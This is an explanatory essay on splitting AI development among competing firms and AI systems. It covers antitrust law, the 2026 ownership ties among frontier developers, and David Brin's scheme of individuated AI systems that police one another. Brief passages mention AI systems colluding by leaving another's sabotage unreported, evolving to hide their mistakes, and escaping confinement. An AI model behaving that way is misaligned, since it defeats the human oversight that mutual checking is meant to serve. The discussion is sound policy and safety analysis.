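# Splitting AI development among competing organisations and keeping them rivals

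## What could be split, and who controls AI development now

Splitting the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among rivals is a proposal to prevent any single company, government or AI system from holding decisive power, meaning power that nobody else could resist or undo. Several companies or AI systems of similar strength would exist side by side, each with the means and the motive to notice and stop misbehaviour by the others. Older versions of this idea appear in constitutions that have courts and parliaments check one another, and in competition law, which forbids firms to take over a market by unfair means or agree not to compete.

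Supporters of splitting AI development disagree about what to divide. Some would break up companies. Others would leave companies whole but bar them from owning their suppliers or customers. Still others care more about the AI systems than about the companies.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer adjusts the weights by training the model on text, images and other data until it can write, program or hold a conversation. An AI system is a model together with the software it uses to act. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

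A monopoly is a market with one seller and no close substitute for its product. Market power is milder and much more common. A firm has it when it can raise prices or worsen its service without losing so many customers that it ends up worse off. A firm can have a lot of market power even when it has several competitors.

Collusion is coordination among supposed rivals that benefits them at the expense of those their rivalry was meant to serve. Companies that secretly fix prices are the standard example. With AI systems, the word also covers cases where no money changes hands, such as when one system is assigned to check another's code for sabotage, finds some and doesn't report it.

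Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or humanity intend. These intentions can conflict, so a system that obeys its developer perfectly could still harm people if the developer wanted it to. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about when or whether anyone will build it, but much of the worry about decisive power is that whoever builds it first, or the system itself, could gain such power.

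### Three things that could be divided

**The developer.** A horizontal breakup divides one company into several that compete in the same market. For instance, a court might order a developer to form two companies, each with part of the staff and part of the computing contracts. The usual aim is economic, because customers who can switch to a competitor get lower prices and better products. A breakup can also have a political aim. A company that alone could supply the best AI would have strong bargaining power with a government that depended on it, and a breakup would reduce that power. Competition law supplies some grounds for such an order, mostly in cases about monopolies and mergers.

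**The supply chain.** The AI supply chain has four stages. Chip companies such as Nvidia design the processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with those chips and rent out the capacity. Developers use that capacity to train and run models, and application companies build products on top, such as assistants for programmers. Google works at all four stages. Structural separation is a rule that forbids one company from owning two of these stages, such as cloud computing and AI models. It is meant to prevent the owner of a scarce stage from favouring its own models, charging competing developers more, or putting them at the back of the queue for chips. A company that already owns both stages would have to sell or spin off part of its business, by order or by agreement, which is called a divestiture.

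**The AI systems.** A model is a file, and anyone who holds it can run thousands of copies at once. If those copies share an aim that conflicts with human interests, adding more of them provides no check. Individuation means giving each AI system a separate, verifiable identity to which its acts can be traced, so that one system can catch another and somebody can hold the one responsible to account. The science-fiction author David Brin is the best-known advocate of this approach. Its main purpose is to prevent an AI system that nobody can resist, not to lower prices.

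In practice, one of these divisions can occur without the others. Suppose the court in the example above let both new companies keep the old company's best model. Customers could immediately choose between two sellers, and political power would be divided between two owners, but both companies would be running the same AI system. Conversely, one company could train several quite different models and have them inspect one another, which might guard against a flaw in any one model but would leave the company as powerful as before.

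### The frontier developers in late 2026

Five American companies belong on almost any list:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models
- Anthropic, which makes Claude
- Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, which makes Gemini
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram
- SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but they matter more as cloud providers and as investors in the companies above. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large models, but an American court could not break them up.

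### Who owns whom

A crossholding is a stake that one company holds in a competitor, supplier or customer. AI development has a lot of them.

Control is clearest at Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus Anthropic filed before the sale, cited in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). None of these shares carries a vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through one special share held by their own company. The investors' shares lack votes only while the investors keep them. Amazon's, for example, become ordinary voting stock when Amazon sells them, according to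 Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds loan notes that can be converted into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but a cap that Amazon chose not to waive for the sale restricts conversion.

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Many customers buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

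Microsoft's share of OpenAI is larger but shrinking. It fell from close to 27 percent after OpenAI restructured in October 2025 to 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September, as reported in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's account of a Microsoft filing. The non-profit that OpenAI grew out of received 26 percent in the restructuring, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, and remains the parent of the business.

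The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI has also loosened. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* described an April 2026 agreement that lets OpenAI sell its products on any cloud, while Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Microsoft announced seven models of its own soon afterwards. It still depends on OpenAI for substantial revenue, which *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) put at $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

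Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone on the list and has invested in several of them. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in a February 2026 funding round, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars*. At the round's $730 billion valuation, that would buy roughly 4 percent of OpenAI. Technopolis News reported that Nvidia committed another $10 billion to Anthropic in a private sale alongside the November flotation. That comes to less than 1 percent of Anthropic.

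Nvidia has also been buying along the AI supply chain. In December 2025 it paid $20 billion for assets of Groq, another chip company. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* ranked that deal as Nvidia's largest. On 2 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reported that the site had more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

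Nvidia does not own Hugging Face yet, and on 4 December it still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to its competitors' chips. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalled his view that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI."

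SpaceX owns its AI developer, xAI, outright. The two merged in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a programming assistant, according to a regulatory filing cited in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX now works at the cloud, model and application stages. It also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, two of the companies it is trying to catch up with.

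Some deals shift control without one company buying another. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, listed several in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026). Microsoft hired the leaders of Inflection AI, a start-up, and licensed its technology, which in his view removed a potential competitor. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.AI.

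### Why several companies may not be several centres of power

An AI developer is an independent centre of power only if it can act against the others, and refuse them, without their permission. Ownership, supply and shared technology can each weaken that ability without changing the number of companies, so counting the five or more American developers that appear to compete openly doesn't show how many are independent.

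A crossholding weakens a company's motive to compete with the company it partly owns. Suppose Amazon's own models win a customer from Claude, and $100 of yearly profit moves from Anthropic to Amazon. Amazon gains $100 but loses $14.60 through its 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic, so its net gain is $85.40. Microsoft, which owns 24 percent of OpenAI, would net $76 if it took the same profit from OpenAI. A company that owned all of its competitor would gain nothing. In general, an investor with a share *s* of its competitor keeps only the fraction 1 − *s* of any profit it takes from that competitor.

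By this calculation, most of the motive remains. Fees and rents weaken it further, because a cloud company earns something even when the customer chooses Claude. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through them in 2025.

Supplying an AI developer's computing can give a company more influence than owning its shares. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they run many of the computers that Claude depends on. In passages that Lichtenberg quoted, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud partners might put their own computing needs first and might learn things about its operations that help their competing products. It described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution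 partners, and competitors". Minority investors can also exert influence through personal contact, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, pointed to court documents in which Microsoft executives gave their views during that crisis on who should sit on the board. Sharma concludes that the crossholdings and the contracts around them "create the appearance of competition while allowing consolidation".

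Others view these arrangements more favourably. Training a frontier model takes more money than almost any start-up can raise alone, so there might be fewer developers without rich partners. Krishnamurthy takes the dependence seriously, but he warned in Bloomberg Government that banning such investments could backfire, because Microsoft might spend the money on its own models if it could not invest in OpenAI. Anthropic presents its ties to three cloud providers as an advantage because they bring it customers it could not easily reach alone. Having several suppliers also makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, and OpenAI has been adding suppliers since its agreement with Microsoft loosened.

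The number of companies is an even poorer guide at the application stage, because a large share of the thousands of AI firms build on models from a handful of developers. Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) describes how Cursor, before SpaceX bought it, competed with Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools while relying on those companies' models. A hundred such firms may compete fiercely on price, but if they all run the same model, a hidden flaw in it reaches all their customers at once, and none of the firms has a different system to catch it with.

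## The case for breaking up AI companies through competition law

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), makes the most detailed legal case for dividing the AI industry. They argue that a few companies control the lower stages of the AI supply chain, that this harms everyone who builds on those stages, and that governments should set rules for the market now instead of waiting for someone to break the law. They want to use antitrust, the American name for competition law, along with tools from the rules that the United States has long applied to railways, telephone networks and other utilities.

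### Concentration at each stage

When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips with machines it can buy only from the Dutch company ASML. Companies in such positions can raise prices or decide whom to serve first. During chip shortages, for example, TSMC put Apple ahead of other customers.

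Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the next stage, cloud computing. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts their combined share of the market at two thirds. Newcomers struggle because data centres are expensive. Customers who want to leave may have to rewrite software that relies on one provider's tools, and some providers charge a fee for moving data out. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch.

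At the model stage, they describe a feedback loop in addition to the high cost of training. The first successful product attracts users, whose questions and corrections become training data. That data improves the model, which attracts more users. They expect only one or a few models to survive for many kinds of use, because a newcomer has to compete without that data.

The evidence since then is mixed. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025. Anthropic had 40 percent of that spending, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. OpenAI had held half of the market at the end of 2023, so being first did not protect its lead, but the top three companies still took 88 percent of the spending in 2025.

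Most application companies rely on models from developers that may also compete with them, as Cursor did before SpaceX bought it. Such a developer can charge other companies more, give its own product new models sooner, or cut off a competitor's access. Investors who expect this may refuse to fund start-ups that a dominant platform could drive out of business, so some products never get built.

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a programming assistant whose default model came from Anthropic. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan's reason is an ordinary commercial one, but Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which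 competes with Windsurf. Some frustrated Windsurf users left for other products. OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up bought the rest.

Narechania and Sitaraman are concerned about more than prices and products. If one factory or cloud company fails, hospitals, banks and government agencies could fail with it. Profits go to a small number of executives and shareholders, who can turn wealth into political influence, and the same companies increasingly shape what people read. Three or four companies could cause all of these harms, even if none had a monopoly.

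### Which companies the reformers would split

Narechania and Sitaraman's boldest proposal is structural separation between the cloud and the two stages above it, models and applications. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's. The main practical advantage of such a rule is that it is easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check what a company owns. If the rule instead required equal treatment, the regulator would have to examine prices, delays and places in the queue for chips.

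Separation alone would not stop an independent cloud company from overcharging everyone or favouring one customer over another. They would therefore also require cloud companies to serve all customers on similar terms, and perhaps limit the prices they can charge. They also suggest a publicly owned cloud, user-owned cooperatives, and technical standards that make it easier to switch providers. They don't expect freely downloadable models to solve the problem, because anyone who runs such a model at scale still needs chips and a cloud.

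Ramzanali, of Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, drafted a law that would separate companies that rent out computing capacity and the basic tools for using it from those that make AI models, applications and other finished software. Amazon, for instance, would have to sell its cloud business, and the two companies could not share staff or directors. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might even gain, partly because some customers avoid a cloud owned by a competitor.

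The draft exempts companies that build data centres only for their own use, so Meta could keep training models in its own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI would also avoid being broken up as long as they did not rent out computing capacity. SpaceX, which does rent it out, would probably have to choose between that business and Grok.

AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several places where a law could draw the line. AI Now is a research institute critical of large technology companies. Its options would affect different companies:

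- Bar cloud companies from the market for AI models. Google would have to give up either Gemini or its cloud business.
- Make the large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, whether or not they also make models.
- Bar model companies from other AI markets. Read broadly, this would separate ChatGPT from the GPT models behind it.
- Bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. Nvidia could not hold its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

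Ramzanali and Rajan offer a milder alternative, a neutrality rule that would not break companies up. It would forbid model companies from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers, including their own products, in access, speed, price or quality. Companies could still refuse to serve criminals, for example, and charge more for faster service. The rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

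None of these proposals would divide a frontier developer into two competing developers. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek treat breakups as a last resort in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They think the most capable models may tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm could supply them more cheaply than two. They would first try to keep the market open to newcomers, stop model companies from extending their power into applications, and set standards for quality and safety.

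Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further in October 2025. Asked whether the government should break up OpenAI, he answered "I do", according to Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up*. He called it part of a deeper issue and listed worries including job losses, AI companions and superintelligence. OpenAI replied that it was a newcomer in a field that a few large technology companies had shaped for decades, and that it had grown because people found its products useful. OpenAI was ten years old, and Axios noted that breaking up such a young company would be unprecedented. AT&T, by comparison, was 99 years old when it had to split.

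A breakup would not address all of Sanders's worries, because two smaller companies could still build superintelligence. On 3 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a forthcoming bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban.

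*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban more than its name suggests. It covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would apply regardless of how many companies were building such a system.

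### What a court can order under existing law

Section 2 of America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolising a market or attempting to do so. To prove monopolisation under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the government must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept that power by improper means. A company may therefore be large, and may even hold a monopoly if it won it through a better product, business skill or luck. It may also charge high prices.

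No frontier developer clearly meets the first condition. Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb, from a 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, is that 90 percent of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60 percent is doubtful and 33 percent is certainly too little. Anthropic's 40 percent in the Menlo estimates is much closer to 33 percent than to 90. A prosecutor could try to define a narrower market, such as models for programming, but would have to persuade the court that customers had no good substitutes.

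Improper means are also hard to prove, because the Supreme Court has narrowed the law over the past forty years. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court found that AT&T had no duty to sell to them, and so no duty to offer terms on which they could compete. A cloud company that charged competing developers high prices while selling its own model cheaply could rely on the same reasoning. Narechania and Sitaraman found similar obstacles to claims about selling below cost and refusing access to essential facilities.

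Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 is easier to use, but it covers only acquisitions. It bars a company from buying shares or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially or tend to create a monopoly. Because of the word "may", the government can act before any harm occurs. It can also challenge a partial stake or a purchase completed years earlier, and the usual remedy is a forced sale.

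The merger guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023 measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. The four shares in the Menlo estimates give

40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834,

far above the 1,800 at which the guidelines call a market highly concentrated. If Google bought OpenAI, the score would rise by 2 × 27 × 21 = 1,134. In such a market, the guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100. But a high score that arises without any acquisition gives a court nothing to undo. Section 7 might therefore stop Nvidia from buying Hugging Face, but it offers little against a developer that grew by hiring researchers and training models.

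Winning a section 2 case doesn't guarantee a breakup either. In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for the rest of its software. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the breakup. The government could prove the offence just by showing that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have helped to preserve the monopoly, but the court wanted clearer evidence of a significant causal connection between the two before it would accept a breakup. If Microsoft would have dominated anyway, splitting it would do more than undo the effects of its offence.

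The court also observed that most past breakups involved companies formed by mergers. Such companies may still have separate factories, staff and accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic grew mainly without mergers, so a judge would find few natural places to divide them.

### The cases against Google and Meta

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and possibly its Android phone software. In September 2025, Mehta refused to order either sale, partly because he found the link between Google's illegal conduct and its dominance too weak to justify a breakup. He prohibited exclusive distribution contracts and made Google share some search data with competitors, but Google could still pay Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on its devices.

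Mehta also counted AI in Google's favour, reasoning that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might take some of its search business. Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief urging the appeals court to reconsider the remedies, argue that the search monopoly instead gives Google an advantage in AI. They say it provided the money, computers and data Google used to build Gemini. Google then placed AI summaries above its search results, reaching billions of people at once. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Ramzanali and Thayer see this as a repeat of the companies' search deal in AI, the market that was supposed to restrain Google.

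Both sides appealed. Ramzanali and Thayer, writing in the second half of 2026, expected the D.C. Circuit to consider the case in the coming months. The ruling will matter to AI developers because this court wrote the 2001 Microsoft test.

In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange, where those sales take place. Ramzanali and Thayer complained that the remedies in American and European rulings against Google, including those on advertising, had so far been fines and duties such as sharing information.

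The FTC did worse against Meta, which it sued in 2020 to force the sale of Instagram and WhatsApp. It said Meta had bought them to remove competitors. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now spent so much time on TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling took nearly five years, during which the market changed a great deal, and AI markets have been changing faster.

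The FTC has also studied AI partnerships. In January 2024, it demanded information from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the deals between them. In its report a year later, the FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law. But it found that one cloud company had made a start-up wait longer for scarce chips so that it could serve a developer it had partnered with, a case Ramzanali and Rajan cite.

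### What would need a new law

Only Congress could break up a developer that hadn't violated any law. It could also act on grounds that a court can't use on its own, such as the companies' political power or the danger of their products. And it could apply one rule, such as a ban on crossholdings, to every company at once, whereas a court decides one case at a time. Private lawsuits can't easily substitute for legislation because, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, AI companies depend on one another's chips, cloud services and models, so they have reasons to avoid suing.

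Congress has imposed such separations on railways and banks but has been less willing to impose them on technology companies. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which never passed, would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest.

The FTC might be able to impose neutrality without a new law from Congress, through its power to act against unfair methods of competition. Ramzanali and Rajan still prefer a law, because they expect companies to challenge an FTC rule in court. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that regulation can fail to achieve its purpose and can make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

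### Barnett's defence of the partnerships

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) makes the main case against acting now. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, compares competition regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

He criticises the theory of monopoly leverage, which holds that a company can use its dominance in one market to take over another. He points out that antitrust scholars accept this theory only in particular circumstances. In other cases, they regard combining two products as harmless or even helpful, since it can save customers money and trouble.

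Cloud companies bring money and data centres to these partnerships, while developers bring researchers who know how to build models. Barnett thinks combining these makes it easier for new developers to enter the market. Most developers also work with several cloud companies, which makes it difficult for any one cloud company to shut out the others.

He doubts that technology companies stay dominant for long in any case. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, but both collapsed after the iPhone and Android appeared. Some facts about AI fit this pattern. OpenAI lost its lead in sales to businesses within two years, and its contract with Microsoft has loosened.

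Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market leader can do lasting damage even if it leads only briefly. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has market power for a few months after releasing a major model. A start-up that loses access to the best model during those months may not survive long enough to benefit from the next change of leader. They add that one developer might take a permanent lead if models learn to improve themselves better than people can.

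Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened without the partnerships. A ban on investment by cloud companies would have done little harm if Anthropic could have found the same money and chips elsewhere, but would have left Google with one fewer competitor if it couldn't. This can't be tested, but the size of Anthropic's computing contracts with Amazon and Google suggests that few other suppliers could have met its needs. I would therefore give Barnett's argument considerable weight against a ban, but less against a neutrality rule, which would let the investments continue. His argument also does little to reassure people who worry mainly about political power, because he judges the partnerships by whether customers get better and cheaper products.

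### Dividing a frontier developer in two

*Developing safer AI* (2025), published in *AI and Society*, argues that rivalry makes AI safer. It recommends that governments encourage the independent development of competing AI systems and use the Sherman Act to limit the scope of any one system. There would then be many capable systems with few connections between them, and some could identify and stop one that went rogue. The threat of being stopped is meant to deter any rational person or AI system from trying to seize control.

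Courts currently read the Sherman Act as giving them no power to limit a system merely because it is capable. Even a lawful breakup might not produce independently developed systems, for example if a court ordered a developer with 40 percent of the model market, 5,000 employees and contracts for 4 gigawatts of computing capacity to split into two equal companies.

The developer's staff, computing capacity and contracts have to be divided between the two companies. Each company gets 2,500 employees and 2 gigawatts, but a research team that works well together may not work as well once split. Each customer contract must go to one company or be rewritten for both. The cloud suppliers may demand new terms before they agree to split their contracts. Ownership has to be separated too. If existing shareholders receive shares in both companies, they will have less reason to want the companies to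 compete. If the developer had been Anthropic, Amazon and Google would each start with a stake in both.

When an AI company is split in two, both new companies can have a full copy of its model weights and code at almost no cost. If only one received them, the other would have little to sell until it had trained its own model, so a judge who wanted two working competitors would probably give both a copy. The two companies would then start out selling the same model under different names.

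The split is good for price competition. Replacing one 40 percent share with two 20 percent shares lowers the merger guidelines' concentration score by 800, from 2,834 to 2,034. Suppose the old company charged $5 for an amount of use that cost it $2 to supply. If one successor cuts its price to $4.90, customers can switch without losing any quality, so the other has to follow. They could keep undercutting each other until the price was close to $2. The price would stop falling sooner if both ran out of computing capacity, since a company already using all its machines gains nothing by attracting more customers.

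Lower prices also leave less money for the next model. If the old company planned to use 60 percent of its computers for its next training run, neither successor could match that, because each would have only half the computers. A successor using all its computers would need 20 percent longer and would have none left to serve customers during the run. The two companies might settle for smaller models, raise more money, or ask to merge again.

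Mutual checking gains much less at first. Suppose the model fails to notice 10 percent of the security flaws in the programs it inspects. If a second, unrelated model failed equally often and its mistakes were independent, both would miss the same flaw only 1 percent of the time. In general, if each inspector misses a share *p* of flaws and their mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

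*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

If each of two inspections misses 10 percent of problems (*p* = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), both miss 5.5 percent of problems. Two copies of the same model make nearly the same mistakes, so *r* is close to 1 and the second inspection finds almost nothing that the first missed.

The models would become less alike as each company trained new ones. A court could encourage this, for example by applying Ramzanali's ban on shared staff and directors, forbidding the companies to exchange research, or requiring each to train its next model from scratch, at great expense. While the models were still the same, either company's management could refuse a government's demands or report the other's misconduct, which is some protection against one owner abusing its power. But neither would have much reason to publicise a flaw in the other's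 model, since its own customers would be using the same one.

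## The case for making AI systems separate rivals that police one another

Some writers want the AI systems themselves to be rivals, since the two halves of a split company could keep running the same model. David Brin set out his plan for this in a 2023 WIRED article, *Give Every AI a Soul*.

Brin argues that people have only ever restrained thieves, kings and feudal lords by making the powerful answer to rivals of similar strength, which he calls reciprocal accountability. Lawyers oppose lawyers in court, companies compete in markets, and scientists look for errors in one another's work, all under rules meant to limit cheating. He admits that this has never worked perfectly. But he expects that AI systems will soon act too quickly for people to follow, and he thinks only other AI systems will be fast enough to catch the ones that lie or cheat.

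### Brin's proposal

Brin thinks most discussions of AI assume one of three formats, each of which resembles a way that human societies have failed:

- **Feudalism.** A few large institutions, such as Microsoft, Google or the Chinese state, run the AI systems for their own purposes.
- **Chaos.** AI software copies itself without limit and spreads through every network, like the monster in the 1958 film *The Blob*.
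- **Despotism.** The systems merge into a single ruler, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

He rejects all three because none provides a reliable way to hold a powerful AI system to account. By this reasoning, a court that broke up Google or OpenAI would create more feudal lords without making their AI systems easier to hold to account.

His alternative is a limited number of separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength. They have to be separate because nobody can punish something without boundaries. They have to be roughly equal because a weak system could do little about the misconduct of a much stronger one.

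Each individual would have a registered "true name", a term Brin takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, and an address in the physical world, because cheats can fake a name that consists only of a code. One option is to keep the register on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one party to alter. Brin doubts that this would be enough, because the proofs that blockchains are secure rest on theories that a cleverer AI system might overturn. He would instead require every system above a certain level of ability to keep a "soul kernel" in a specific piece of computer memory, though it could do nearly all its work elsewhere. Anyone dealing with the system could query the kernel to confirm which system was doing the work, much as a police officer checks a driver's licence. Less capable systems would need a system with a kernel to vouch for them.

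Enforcement would come mainly from customers, companies and other AI systems refusing to do business with any system that failed the check. A system could lose its kernel through a court case, or because the owner of the computer disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, offer a revised version of itself, or operate as an outlaw. Brin expects such refusals to spread faster than any parliament could pass a law. He worries that countries and companies will opt out of regulation when that suits them, but the same temptation applies to his scheme, since a company might save money by using a system with no kernel.

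Finally, systems would earn rewards for exposing misconduct and helping to stop it. Brin suggests giving them more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list every kind of misconduct in advance, and people would keep some say over what counted.

### Why Brin expects it to outlast human regulators

Human regulators need public attention, political agreement and time to write rules, and the systems they regulate may change completely in the meantime. Rival AI systems don't have this problem, because if all the systems become twice as capable, so do those watching the others. Brin therefore thinks rivalry could keep restraining AI systems after people had lost the ability to check them directly.

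This assumes that the ability to detect cheating grows as fast as the ability to cheat, and that the systems will want to take part. Brin offers them two reasons to do so. The first, which he credits to the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, is that none of the three familiar formats could lead to citizenship. A democracy can't sensibly give votes to software that can copy itself before an election, but it might give them to a limited number of individual AIs. The second is self-interest, since Brin believes open, competitive societies have been far more inventive than those ruled from the top.

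He leaves the details open, noting that he trained as a physicist, not a computer scientist, and he declines to design the courts. "I don't know that it will work," he writes, but he adds that nothing else possibly can.

### What Brin changed in 2026

Brin's book *AiLIEN MINDS*, published in March 2026, has a chapter on the choice of format. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), Brin corrected a chatbot's summary of the book that presented competition among AI systems as one of his wilder ideas. He replied that the idea was not unusual, and that his real subject was how to give the systems a reason to hold one another accountable.

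Brin's answer now includes selective reproduction, in which AI systems that succeed in exposing misconduct would be copied more often. He thinks AI systems have already begun to evolve, because some get copied and others don't. If developers and customers mostly copy systems that hide their mistakes well, later systems will tend to hide mistakes too. He expects incentives to expose misconduct to have longer-lasting effects than any attempt to design good behaviour into a single system.

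He also now wants AI systems to earn their individuality. In the 2023 essay, he wanted powerful AI systems to say "I am me", but he has since proposed that only the very best should use the word "I", and only after they have criticised one another's worthiness.

In *AIlien Minds – May-June Updates* (2026), Brin argues against relying on isolation. He discusses a version of Google's Gemini that runs on a single disconnected server and vanishes when someone pulls the plug. In his view, confining AI systems gives them an incentive to escape, and those that do will be the ancestors of later systems. He wants to attract systems into taking on separate identities rather than lock them up.

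Brin comes closer to supporting regulation in two other statements. In an interview, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he called for compulsory digital licences for every AI agent, as well as protective "white hat" systems to fight malicious ones. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he conceded that AI systems, which can divide whenever they like, might find it hard to stay divided and compete sincerely. He thinks every competitive system needs somebody to make its rules, and he imagines a very light-handed "overmind" that could make them without taking over. The overmind would help to keep the rivals apart, but it would also be a single body with authority over all of them, and Brin doesn't explain what would restrain it.

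### Earlier versions and early critics

The idea is older than today's AI companies. Foresight Institute's *Mind children* credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published a book of that name in the 1980s. It also quotes an earlier essay in which Brin hoped for "a great diversity of mega minds" competing under civil rules.

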